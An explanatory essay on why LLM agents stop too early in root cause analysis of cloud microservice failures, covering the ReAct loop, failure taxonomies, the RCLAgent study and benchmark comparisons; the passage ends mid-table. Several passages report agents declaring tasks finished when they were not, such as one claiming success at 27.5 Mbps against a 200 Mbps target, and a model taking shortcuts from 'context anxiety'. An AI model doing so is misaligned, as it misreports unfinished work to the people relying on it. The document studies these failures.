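# Why a single AI agent stops at the symptom: premature termination in LLM tool-use loops

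## The tool-use loop, symptoms and origins

Premature termination happens when an AI agent gives its final answer before gathering the evidence the task requires. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) together with a program that runs tools for it, such as a search engine, a database query or a command line. Premature termination is especially harmful in root cause analysis, the work of finding out why a software system broke down, where an agent that stops early tends to name a visible effect of the fault as its cause. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought*, examined 100 failed diagnoses by a single agent and found this pattern in more than half of them.

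Cloud software is a good setting for studying this problem because researchers can break a system on purpose and so know the true cause. They can also see from the record of the agent's tool calls how far it had investigated before it answered.

### The loop and its exit

The usual design of such agents goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a name that joins "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier work had mostly treated the two apart: a model either reasoned in text with no access to outside facts, or issued actions without writing down any reasoning. ReAct alternates them. At step $t$ the model receives a context

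$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which holds every observation $o$ and every action $a$ so far, and it produces the next action $a_t$. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions to include any piece of language. They call such a piece a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so influences what the model writes next.

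For questions about Wikipedia the model had three tool actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" ended the task with an answer. One worked example, which the researchers placed in the prompt as a pattern to imitate, asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends. It runs as follows:

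1. A thought sets out the plan, and a search for "Colorado orogeny" returns a general description.
2. A lookup of "eastern sector" shows that this sector extends into the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name covers two different regions.
4. A search for the American region returns a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The finish action submits that range.

Nothing in the loop enforces steps 3 and 4. The model can take the finish action from the beginning, and the program would accept "High Plains", or a height the model recalled from training, as readily as the correct range. The model chooses to stop in the same way that it chooses its next search.

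Current products often drop the explicit finish action. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the loop behind the coding agent Claude Code, the loop runs until the model responds without a tool call, and that response becomes the result. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for its Copilot command-line agent. The surrounding program is "purely mechanical", running the tools the model requests and calling the model again, while the model is "the decision-maker for when to stop". In GitHub's example, a user asks how part of a codebase works. The model searches the code, reads several files, reads more files, and in its fourth turn writes text without requesting a tool, which ends the loop. The loop would have ended in the second turn if the model had written that text then.

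*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines where the signal to stop comes from in 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them the model generates it, as a keyword in its text, a call to a special finishing tool or, most often, a reply that contains no tool call. Three frameworks compute the decision from the program's own state, and the documentation of the last one is unclear. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, so the count shows that the practice is common but not exactly how common. The paper also examines the source code of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In OpenHands, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task, although a separate status exists for an agent that is stuck.

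### How a fault spreads through a cloud application

A large cloud application consists of many small programs, called services or microservices, that call one another over a network. One customer click can set off a long, branching series of calls. Engineers cannot watch all of this directly, so they add code that makes each service emit signals. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that maintains a common standard for these signals, lists three. Logs are timestamped text messages about events. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as memory use or the share of requests that fail. A trace records the path of one request through the system. It consists of spans, each of which covers one operation and includes the service's name, the start time, the duration and a link to the operation that called it. Engineers can use many traces to draw a dependency graph, a map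 of which services rely on which others.

In an invented example, a shop runs three services. The storefront builds the web page and calls the order service, which calls the inventory service to check stock. At 14:02, someone changes a line in the inventory service's configuration, cutting its limit on open database connections from 50 to 2. Requests now queue for a connection, and a stock check takes eight seconds. The order service waits three seconds, cancels the call and logs a timeout. The storefront receives no order data and returns an error page.

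An agent that starts from the customer's complaint reaches these facts in reverse order, and after each one it could write an answer.

| Possible answer | Where the agent finds it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The storefront is returning errors | Storefront log | Why the call to the order service failed |
| The order service is timing out | Order service log, or the trace | Why the inventory service is slow |
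| The inventory service has had only two database connections since 14:02 | Inventory metrics and configuration history | Nothing inside the system |

All three statements are true. The page error and the timeout are symptoms, the observed effects of a fault. The inventory service, with its bad configuration, is the origin, or root cause, which is the component or change that started the failure. The sequence from inventory through orders to the storefront is the causal chain. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the company's guide to running large services, distinguishes what is broken from why, and notes that the "why" may be an intermediate cause. In one of its examples, a site returns error pages because database servers are refusing connections, but an engineer would still want to know why the servers are refusing them.

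Zhang and colleagues define the root cause as the smallest component that directly triggers the failure, and they assume that every incident has exactly one. This assumption makes scoring possible but is somewhat unrealistic, since an outage can require two faults at once. Under their definition, "inventory service" is a complete answer in the shop example, while a stricter task might also require the configuration change. Writers also use "downstream" in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues use it for the services that a service relies on, so they search downstream for the cause, whereas others say that damage flows downstream from its source. The phrase "toward the origin" avoids this confusion. In the shop, it means going from the storefront to orders to inventory.

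### Premature termination and four other failures

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give premature termination a formal definition. They describe ten ways in which agents fail, each as the violation of a condition that a sound run should satisfy. For premature termination the violation is

$$\neg\,\mathrm{goalMet}(\mathit{output}_{last}, \mathrm{endReq}(H)).$$

Here $H$ is the whole history of the run, $\mathrm{endReq}(H)$ is the set of end conditions in that history's instructions, and $\mathrm{goalMet}$ is a judgement on whether the last output satisfies them. Another language model can make this judgement. In other words, the agent has stopped without meeting the required end condition. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 things that go wrong in agent workflows, lists the same fault as "Stopping Too Early", which can arise in both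 planning and execution.

Some agents stop when the task is plainly unfinished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an agent that was given a whole research task, wrote a hypothesis and announced that it was stopping. It ended its run after four turns and about 65 seconds, without writing or running any experiment. In a telecom support task from Wang and colleagues, another agent measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second and then declared the work done, although the task required at least 200.

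This definition is harder to apply to diagnosis, because the result depends on what the end condition requires. If the instructions ask only for the name of a faulty component and a short explanation, "the order service, because it is timing out" formally satisfies them, even if another component is causing the timeouts. That answer counts as premature only if the end condition also requires the agent to have followed the causal chain far enough to rule out a cause beyond the one it names. In root cause analysis, then, premature termination means answering before the agent has that evidence.

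A wrong answer can come about in other ways, and four of them are easy to confuse with stopping early.

In *evidence dilution*, the agent retrieves the right clue, but other material fills its context and the clue drops out of the answer or down the ranking. In the shop, the agent reads the inventory configuration, then reads forty healthy metrics from elsewhere and blames the order service. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from what they call shallow reasoning, in which the model stops searching before it reaches the true cause.

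An agent *misreads evidence* when it sees the decisive fact but draws the wrong conclusion from it, for instance by assuming that two connections is the normal setting. Yao and colleagues labelled 50 wrong answers from their ReAct agent by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that included runs repeating the same steps without progress.

When a run reaches its step limit, the program ends it, not the model. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another because they found that more steps did not help. Fewer than 1% of the correct answers on the first set used all seven. Anthropic's loop returns a specific error when a run reaches its turn limit, so a developer can distinguish that run from one in which the model ended the run by answering.

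*The evidence may be missing from the data.* If the inventory service emits no metrics and nobody keeps its configuration history, the agent cannot find the cause by searching. Bi and colleagues use the term "insufficient context" when an agent correctly reports that information is missing. An empty search is weaker proof that information is absent. Yao and colleagues attributed 23% of their wrong answers to searches that returned nothing useful, but a differently worded search might have succeeded.

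The value of one more tool call differs among these failures. An agent that stopped early could have made the call and learned something it needed. An agent with diluted or misread evidence already had what it needed, and further calls might have made the clue harder to find. An agent at its step limit could not make another call, and where data was missing, the call would have returned nothing. In practice, these failures can be hard to tell apart. Bi and colleagues' category for agents that overlook information in their history also includes agents that reach a firm conclusion without citing any support, as an agent that stops at a symptom may well do. The final answer alone rarely shows which failure occurred, so identifying it usually requires the record of what the agent retrieved and in what order.

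### Why nothing marks a diagnosis as finished

Programming tasks often come with a signal from outside the model. In the example that Anthropic gives, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a login module. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. If the test suite is complete, covering everything the code must do, a pass means that the work is done, and a failure means that it is not, however confident the model's text may sound. (Real suites have gaps, so real agents can stop too early here as well.)

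During a diagnosis, no tool confirms that the agent has found the origin of the fault. Reading a log or a metric gives the agent another fact, and each fact on the causal chain explains the one found before it. The timeout, for example, does cause the page error. An explanation that accounts for the complaint therefore looks much the same to the agent whether it is one step or three steps from the origin, and the agent can't check it against the researchers' answer key.

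An agent that works from recorded data cannot test its diagnosis by repairing the system and watching the result. Even on a live system, this test can mislead. Suppose the agent blames the order service and raises its timeout from three seconds to ten. The error page disappears, but customers now wait eight seconds for each stock check, and the inventory service still has two connections.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 developers and reliability engineers and found that they follow abnormal calls from service to service and stop once they have isolated the deepest abnormal component. Applying this rule requires evidence about the next component, which an agent lacks if it has stopped too early. Agent builders rely on weaker signals. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) lists four: a model's own "done", an approved checklist, a long answer after several tool calls, and a second model's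 opinion that the answer is plausible. None of these necessarily identifies which observation supports which claim. Liu proposes an exit check, a test outside the model that an answer must pass before the run may end.

### How researchers score a diagnosis

Many systems return a ranked list of suspects. Recall@$k$ is the share of incidents in which the true cause appears among the first $k$ suspects. Suppose an agent diagnoses four incidents. It ranks the true cause first in one, second in another and fourth in a third, and leaves it off the list in the last. Recall@1 is then 1/4, or 25%, Recall@3 is 2/4, or 50%, and Recall@5 is 3/4, or 75%.

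Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) condenses the list into one figure. For a set $A$ of incidents,

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}\frac{1}{\mathrm{Rank}_i},$$

where $\mathrm{Rank}_i$ is the position of the true cause in the list for incident $i$. Zhang and colleagues treat a cause outside the top ten as having infinite rank, so it adds zero. The four incidents above give $(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 0.44$. The measure rewards first place heavily: a move from second to first adds twice as much as a move from fourth to second.

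Language models can give different answers to the same problem on different runs, so two further measures take repeated runs into account. Pass@$k$ is the share of incidents that the agent solves in at least one of $k$ runs, and Majority@$k$ is the share that it solves in more than half of them. Suppose an agent attempts four incidents three times each and succeeds in three, two, one and zero runs respectively. Pass@3 is 75%, because the agent solved three of the four incidents at least once. Majority@3 is 50%, because it solved two of the four at least twice. A wide gap between the two figures means that the agent can find the cause but does not do so reliably.

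All four measures score only the agent's answer, not the steps it took to reach it. An agent in the shop could read the order service's timeout, correctly guess that the inventory service is at fault without opening any of its logs, and get full marks.

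## Why 57 of 100 failed diagnoses stopped early, and a recursive alternative

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University and Huawei published a study in which a single agent stopped early in more than half of its failed diagnoses. They first investigated why agents built on language models do badly at root cause analysis, then built RCLAgent, a system in which no model determines how far the search goes.

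For the first question, the researchers used the simplest agent they could build, a single model running the ReAct loop with tools for reading traces, logs and metrics. They left out everything that others had added to such agents, including written diagnostic procedures, voting among several models and statistical estimates of causation, so that any weakness would come from the loop itself.

The incidents came from AIOps 2022, a public dataset recorded on an online shop with seven microservices. The shop runs several copies of each service, called pods, for a total of 44 pods on six machines. An incident is a request that took more than 100 times as long as usual, and the agent has to name the service, pod or machine at fault. The plain agent ranked the true cause first in 9% of incidents and among its top ten candidates in 48%.

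### How the 100 diagnoses failed

In 57 of the 100 failures, the agent stopped early and settled on a symptom such as an error code, an abnormal metric or a failing service.

The other 43 failures were cases of evidence dilution. In 8, the agent retrieved explicit evidence of the true cause but left that cause out of its answer. In the other 35, the answer listed the true cause below at least one wrong cause. Any diagnosis that did not put the true cause first counted as a failure, so an engineer who worked down the list could still have found the fault in about a third of the failed cases.

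These two categories cover all 100 failures, so none is classed as misread evidence or missing data. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how they chose the 100 cases or whether a second person checked the labels. A more careful classification suggests that misreading is common. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai, a general-purpose research agent that the team had adapted to fault diagnosis. Two team members labelled every run independently, and a run could have several labels. In 62% of the failed runs with a Qwen model and 86% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent misunderstood what a measurement meant, for example by confusing the calling service with the called one. It took silence or missing data as a sign of health in 44% of the failed Qwen runs and 30% of the failed Claude runs.

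An agent that makes this last mistake has a reason to stop. If the inventory service in the shop example emits no errors because it is barely running, an agent may rule it out and blame the order service. Zhang and colleagues would presumably count that run as stopping early, even though the agent checked the right component. Their 57 cases are best understood as runs that ended before the agent identified the origin of the failure, for whatever reason.

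### The packet-loss incident

The one failure that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail took place on March 21, 2022. The fault was packet loss, in which a network drops some of the data sent across it, and it affected one pod of the recommendation service. The trace of a slow request recorded these times:

| Part of the request | Duration |
|---|---|
| Whole request, measured at the storefront | 48,276 ms |
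| Call to the recommendation service, measured by the storefront | 48,213 ms |
| The same call, measured inside the recommendation service | 2 ms |
| Each of seven calls to the product catalogue | 4–10 ms |
| Call to the advertising service | 6 ms |
| Call to the shopping cart | 2 ms |
| Calls to the currency service | 0–2 ms |

The call to the recommendation service accounts for 99.9% of the delay. The service finished its work in 2 milliseconds, so the remaining 48,211 milliseconds must have passed on the way there or back. That points to this pod's network connection. The diagnosis needs both measurements, because the storefront's figure alone would fit a slow recommendation service, and the service's own figure looks healthy.

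The agent had both numbers in its context. It then called the metric and log tools for all nine services in the trace. The product catalogue appeared eight times, across three pods, and so produced three times as many tool results as the faulty pod. Nearly all of these results were normal, but the agent still ranked the product catalogue first, with its pods close behind, and put the faulty pod seventh.

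This incident illustrates evidence dilution rather than early stopping. The agent examined every service and had the decisive clue before making most of its tool calls. Requiring more steps would have added readings from healthy services.

### Forcing the agent to continue

To find out whether more investigation would have helped in general, Zhang and colleagues made the agent complete a fixed number of rounds through the loop, even if it announced a conclusion sooner, and recorded its diagnosis after each round. They used Qwen-plus on incidents from AIOps 2022 and kept the prompt format, tools, and input and output format the same.

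As the number of rounds increased, accuracy, measured by mean reciprocal rank, rose steadily, and the time per diagnosis rose almost linearly. The accuracy gain means that after a few rounds the data still contained useful evidence that the agent had not collected but its tools could retrieve. This counts against the idea that most diagnoses failed because the evidence was missing.

It is less clear that the improvement came from depth, meaning movement toward the origin. Each extra round gave the agent a new observation, but also more text in which to reason and another chance to revise its answer. The observation might have come from a service outside the causal chain. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as isolating the effect of "reasoning depth and accumulated context", but these two grew together, along with the amount of computation. To separate them, the researchers could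 have let the agent write for longer without calling tools, or combined the answers from several short runs.

The results at the low end of the scale are also hard to interpret. If the agent would normally stop after five rounds, a run cut off after two shows the harm done by the cutoff, and only results beyond five rounds bear on the agent's own decision to stop. Zhang and colleagues do not report when the agent would have stopped by itself, so part of the rise may come from removing an imposed limit.

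*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, comes closer to a fair test. The researchers waited until the agent declared a task complete, then told it to think again and let it take further actions. Success rose from about 23% to at least 28%. Using the same amount of computation for longer reasoning before each action, or for sampling several possible actions and taking a vote, brought a gain of less than 3%. The test covered only 62 tasks, so five percentage points is about three tasks. When asked to check again too many times, the agent sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

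*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) adds evidence from mathematics problems, which give a model nothing new to observe. The researchers kept models reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever they tried to finish, and accuracy fell as the required length of reasoning increased. Together, these results make it plausible that the improvement Zhang and colleagues saw came from new observations rather than extra computation. Neither study tested fault diagnosis.

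The number of rounds is a poor measure of how far an agent has investigated. Lu and colleagues found that failed runs were usually longer than successful ones. Claude Code, for example, averaged 63 rounds when it was wrong and 51 when it was right. This is consistent with the forced-rounds experiment, because difficult incidents tend to produce both long runs and wrong answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rounds on the same incidents. An agent can take many steps and still stop too early. In one run that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40, never inspected that service's metrics, went back to the symptom and named the affected service as the cause.

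Zhang and colleagues also make the broader claim that the 57 cases reflect an "inherent tendency" of single-agent models to favor early plausible explanations. Their evidence is too narrow to show this, because they reviewed the failures of one minimal agent on one dataset and ran the forced-rounds experiment on one model. An inherent tendency should persist when the program around the model changes. Lu and colleagues ran nine agent frameworks with the same Qwen model on 500 incidents from RCABench, another collection of microservice faults. In the OpenRCA framework, the agent answered as soon as it could, after about six rounds, and was right 47% of the time. In three general-purpose frameworks, the same model continued for 45 to 54 rounds and was right 78% to 80% of the time. Early stopping is common, but it depends heavily on the prompts and the surrounding program.

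### Time and context as explanations

Zhang and colleagues attribute early stopping to the serial form of the loop. Each further step takes more time and lengthens the context, which they say creates an "implicit pressure" to stop. Time and context should be considered separately, because a model can only respond to what is in its input.

A model normally can't tell how much time has passed during a run. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model observes tokens (the short pieces of text that it reads and writes) and does not directly perceive the seconds that pass while it generates them. Delays from hardware, networks and slow tools do not appear in the prompt. Supplying the time does not fully solve this. In the experiments of *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), agents with explicit time information still made tool-use decisions that did not match human preferences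 about elapsed time. A slow loop may lead a developer to set a low step limit or to train a model on short runs, but it cannot by itself pressure the model to stop during a run.

The growing context does reach the model, which receives the whole history again at every turn. If each step adds $m$ tokens, the context after $n$ steps holds $mn$ tokens, and over the whole run the model has read

$$m(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

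If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the model reads 110,000 tokens in total over 10 steps and 1.64 million over 40, which is about fifteen times as much reading for four times as many steps. Reasoning quality also declines well before the context reaches its maximum length, according to *LLM-as-Code* (2026). This is a good explanation of evidence dilution.

There is some evidence that it can also explain early stopping, but whether it does here is more doubtful. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed its context was nearly full, even when plenty of room remained. An instruction at the start of the prompt did not prevent this, so the company had to repeat it at the end. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied this "context anxiety" systematically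 and traced it in part to models' poor estimates of how many tokens a task will need. But Cognition described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context limit, and Zhang and colleagues mostly used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The agents in these diagnoses also stopped too early for this explanation to fit. *Adaptive Root Cause Localization for Microservice Systems with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2025), an earlier version of the same project, describes an agent that often blamed a pod of the checkout service after only two trace queries, when the context was still short. A few more queries would have led it to the email service, where the fault began. A simpler explanation is that the agent already had a plausible answer and nothing in the loop required it to look further.

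### One agent for every span

RCLAgent changes the loop so that something does. It relies on structural guidance, which means that a structure outside the model determines what the system examines next. Here the structure is the trace. A diagnosis proceeds as follows:

1. A program builds a graph of the slow request, linking each span to the spans that it called. No model takes part in this step.
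2. The program gives every span its own agent, which can query the logs and metrics of the component involved. The tools filter the results first. The metric tool, for instance, returns a metric only if it departs from its historical mean by more than three standard deviations within 60 seconds of the incident.
3. Each agent checks its own span. It records whether the span is abnormal, what the main symptoms are and what might explain them.
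4. Each agent then reads the reports from the spans that its own span called, compares them with its own findings, and passes one suspect up to its caller, with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1.
5. The agent for the first span in the request combines the reports that reach it into an overall diagnosis.
6. The program also keeps every agent's own findings in a "global evidence graph" with the same shape as the trace. In a last step, a model reads this graph together with the overall diagnosis and ranks the suspects.

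In the shop example, the inventory agent would find requests queuing for two database connections and report its own service as the suspect. The order agent would see a timeout in its logs, read the inventory report, and name the inventory service as the suspect instead of its own. The storefront agent would do the same. None of them has to decide whether to continue from the order service to the inventory service, because the program has already sent an agent there.

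Agents on separate branches of the trace can work at the same time. At most 100 agents run at once, and the rest wait for a free slot. A trace with 26 spans fits within this limit, while one with 1,000 spans would need at least ten batches. Each agent reads only its own evidence and some short reports, so no single context has to hold the whole investigation.

The short reports have a cost of their own, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express mathematically. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ the messages that agents write from it. Since the messages contain nothing about the answer that was not already in the context,

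$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A single agent that used its whole context perfectly could therefore do at least as well as any group of agents passing summaries. Real models do not use long contexts perfectly. Tran and Kiela predict that a group can catch up, and sometimes win, once a single agent's context has become long or noisy enough. Microservice diagnosis fits that description.

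The packet-loss incident would be a good test of this trade-off. The agent assigned to the recommendation service would see a call that took 2 milliseconds and would probably report a healthy span. An agent closer to the storefront could detect the fault only by comparing that duration with its own 48,213 milliseconds. The report format has no separate field for duration, so the comparison is possible only if the first agent mentioned the duration among the symptoms. Zhang and colleagues do not say how RCLAgent ranked this incident.

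### Accuracy, speed and the choice of model

Zhang and colleagues compared RCLAgent with four other systems based on language models and ten that use statistics or conventional machine learning. Besides AIOps 2022, they also used TrainTicket, a train booking application with 41 microservices, and part of RCAEval, a benchmark made up mainly of resource faults such as overloaded processors. The table lists Recall@1 followed by mean reciprocal rank, both in percent.

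| System | AIOps 2022 | TrainTicket | RCAEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single agent | 9.0 / 17.6 | 22.1 / 32.1 | 13.7 / 18.3 |
| mABC (several agents that vote) | 51.7 / 58.1 | 57.5 / 67.3 | 40.0 / 41.8 |
| GALA (language model with causal statistics) | 33.9 / 42.1 | 59.7 / 64.3 | 45.6 / 58.9 |
| Nezha (no language model) | 6.1 / 9.4 | 86.7 / 90.4 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| RCLAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.4 / 69.7 | 66.4 / 74.1 | 52.3 / 63.0 |
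| RCLAgent with Qwen-3.6-Plus | 65.2 / 73.2 | 82.4 / 86.5 | 56.7 / 71.0 |

RCLAgent shows a very large improvement over the plain agent and also beats the best competing language-model system on each dataset. On TrainTicket, however, Nezha clearly outperforms it. Nezha looks for changes in the shape of traces, such as missing spans, and for particular links among logs, metrics and traces, an approach that suits the TrainTicket data. It fails almost completely on RCAEval because resource faults often slow a system down without changing the shape of its traces. Nezha also needs extensive preparation for each new system, and building its picture of normal behavior took about nine million trace records.

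The study's headline gain of 7.51 percentage points over the second-best approach excludes Nezha. It averages RCLAgent's leads in mean reciprocal rank over the best language-model competitor on each dataset (11.68, 6.82 and 4.04 points), using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the comparison uses the best competitor of any kind, the TrainTicket lead of 6.82 becomes a deficit of 16.29, and the average falls to about −0.2. That standard is harsh, because no single competitor does well on all three datasets, and RCLAgent's real advantage is that it works reasonably well on all of them.

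With Qwen-3.6-Plus, RCLAgent comes within four points of Nezha on TrainTicket, but this result may rest on only 17 incidents. The percentages for the Qwen version match fractions with a denominator of 17, and those for Nezha match fractions with a denominator of 45, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same incidents. With 17 incidents, one diagnosis would change Recall@1 by almost six points.

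The choice of model matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues ran the same design with six models on AIOps 2022. The mean reciprocal rank, averaged over six parts of the dataset, was 70% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% with a version of DeepSeek-R1, 51% with Qwen-2.5-Plus, 27% with Qwen-2.5-Max, 13% with Llama-3.1-70B and 9% with GPT-4. These models are old now, but the comparison is still informative because the program assigned an agent to every span in each case. With GPT-4, the search therefore reached the right component instead of ending too soon, but the model must have misjudged the evidence, used the tools badly or combined the reports wrongly.

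RCLAgent took 41 to 60 seconds per diagnosis, compared with 86 to 90 for the plain agent and 159 to 195 for mABC and GALA. The systems without language models took 0.1 to 25 seconds. RCLAgent's speed comes from running agents in parallel, so its time per diagnosis is a poor measure of total work.

### What the gains show

RCLAgent's design removes the decision that went wrong in the 57 cases, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether it performs better because it stops early less often. They did not sort its remaining failures into the same categories, so we don't know whether the share of answers that fall short of the origin went down, or by how much. Individual agents could also still stop early. Each one runs its own loop and chooses which tools to call, so it could declare its span healthy after reading the logs without checking the metrics.

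A version of the system that used only the overall diagnosis from step 5 beat a version that used only the global evidence graph by 7.3 points on average. Using both added another 5.5 points, so the two summaries complement each other. But both come from agents that cover every span, so the experiment does not measure how much that coverage contributes compared with the filtered tools, the short contexts or the additional model calls.

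The effect of the prompt's wording is also untested. The prompt includes an instruction for every agent to identify the "DEEPEST ROOT CAUSE SERVICE" that started the failure. This is a mild form of depth requirement, a rule that the agent must follow the causal chain to a set point before it answers. The plain agent might have improved considerably with the same instruction.

In the 2025 version of the project, one model led the search along the trace, and Zhang and colleagues addressed early stopping through instructions alone. After the model named a suspect, a second prompt told it to inspect the trace more deeply, even if it had already settled on a cause. Recall@1 rose by 13.3 points from 57.5%. A final prompt to review the whole investigation added another 3.0 points. But the model could not see the metrics until the second prompt, so the 13.3-point gain reflects both the demand for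 depth and the new evidence.

That version also showed that an agent can trace a failure too far. In one incident the model correctly flagged the recommendation service, then continued as instructed to the product catalogue, which the recommendation service calls. The researchers added the final review to recover from such mistakes. Telling an agent to find the deepest failing service is risky for the same reason. In one incident from ITBench, a benchmark covered later, the deepest failing service is not the origin of the failure.

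The older design averaged about 74% Recall@1 on AIOps 2022 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than the 61% for the 2026 version with the same model. mABC's score also fell between the two papers, from 58% to 52%, so the researchers probably changed the set of incidents or the scoring. The figures do not prove that the older design was better, but they also don't support the view that one agent per span was necessary for the gains.

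Differences in computation also confound the comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. These systems beat a single run of one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results. *PACE* lists six resources that a fair comparison should account for: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts and the number of tool calls. It counts a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the resources being compared. Of these, Zhang and colleagues report only time. When Tran and Kiela gave single agents and groups the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts, the single agents did as well or better at all but the smallest budget. Those questions did not involve tools or thousands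 of metrics, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis. A convincing test would give the plain agent a list of every span to check and the same budget as RCLAgent.

The most useful evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared RCLAgent with other systems on RCABench. They grouped incidents by the number of causal steps between the faulty service and the service that raised the alarm. If RCLAgent prevents searches from ending too soon, its accuracy should depend less on that distance. The table shows the percentage of incidents in which each system named the faulty service.

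| System | All incidents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, Qwen | 46.6 | 58.6 | 46.9 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| RCLAgent, Qwen | 53.4 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.6 | 52.4 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 57.1 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 96.8 | 85.7 |

RCLAgent's accuracy stays almost level, as one would expect from a system that routinely examines distant services, while OpenRCA's falls by two-thirds. (The five-step group is small, and its percentages match fractions of 21 incidents.) But RCLAgent finds the cause in only about half of the incidents even when it is close, and the general-purpose agents do much better overall. Lu and colleagues attribute this to RCLAgent's rigid procedure, which checks each span in isolation, whereas the better agents use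 what they have just found to choose their next query. Those agents also used more tokens. ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen used about 1.7 million per incident, compared with 770,000 for RCLAgent and 360,000 for OpenRCA.

RCLAgent also depends on complete traces, because the recorded spans, rather than the model's judgement, limit how far it searches. If a service emits no spans, the program cannot assign an agent to it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may then stop at an observable symptom or blame a neighboring service.

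A stronger model can also avoid a steady decline over longer causal chains while choosing its own queries, as ThinkDepth.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6 does. With Sonnet, the framework averaged 31 rounds, compared with 45 with Qwen, and was right more often.

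## Five models on OpenRCA and the limits of better prompts

Lu and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the program around it. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (February 2026), Kim, Park and colleagues instead ran one agent program with five models on the same 335 incidents, 1,675 runs in all, and recorded how the runs went wrong. Depending on the model, the agent gave a fully correct diagnosis in only 3.9% to 12.5% of incidents.

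### The benchmark and its two-part agent

The incidents come from *OpenRCA* (2025), a benchmark by Xu, Zhang and colleagues. They began with 1,753 failure records from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, and trimmed the larger sets to balance the three. Three engineers then removed incidents whose recorded cause did not fit the data or could not be found in it. This left 335 incidents and 68 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces.

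In each task, the agent gets a 30-minute window and must identify one or more of three things: the faulty component, the time the failure began and the reason, such as high processor load. The prompt lists the possible components and reasons. An answer is fully correct only if every requested item is right, and the time must be right to within a minute, so an agent can find the origin and still fail because its time is wrong.

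OpenRCA's own agent has two parts, both run by language models. A controller decides what to examine and when to conclude. An executor turns the controller's instructions into Python code, runs the code on the data and reports back. The controller works in ReAct steps, so findings about its reasoning can carry over to a single tool-use loop, although the match is imperfect because the controller reads the executor's summaries instead of the results themselves. Misunderstandings between the two parts have no equivalent in a single loop, so findings about them don't carry over.

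Xu and colleagues had already suggested that the models running this agent might be "lazy" and stop early, because about half of its runs ended within ten steps and longer runs were generally more accurate. But the long and short runs covered different incidents, and Lu and colleagues found the reverse pattern on RCABench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also right in about 20% of its very short runs, well above its average, because those incidents were simple.

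### Twelve pitfalls

Kim and colleagues had too many runs to read by hand, so they used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 to analyze them. Claude first described whatever failures it noticed. The researchers merged these descriptions into 12 types, which they call pitfalls, and wrote a yes-or-no question for each, such as "Did the agent mistake a symptom for the root cause?" Claude then answered these questions for each run, and the researchers checked every classification. Narrow questions leave less room for interpretation, but the paper doesn't report how often independent labellers agreed. A person who checks a proposed label may also accept it too readily.

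A run could have several pitfalls. The table shows the percentage of runs with each of the most relevant pitfalls and the percentage of fully correct diagnoses.

| | All runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | Solar Pro 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
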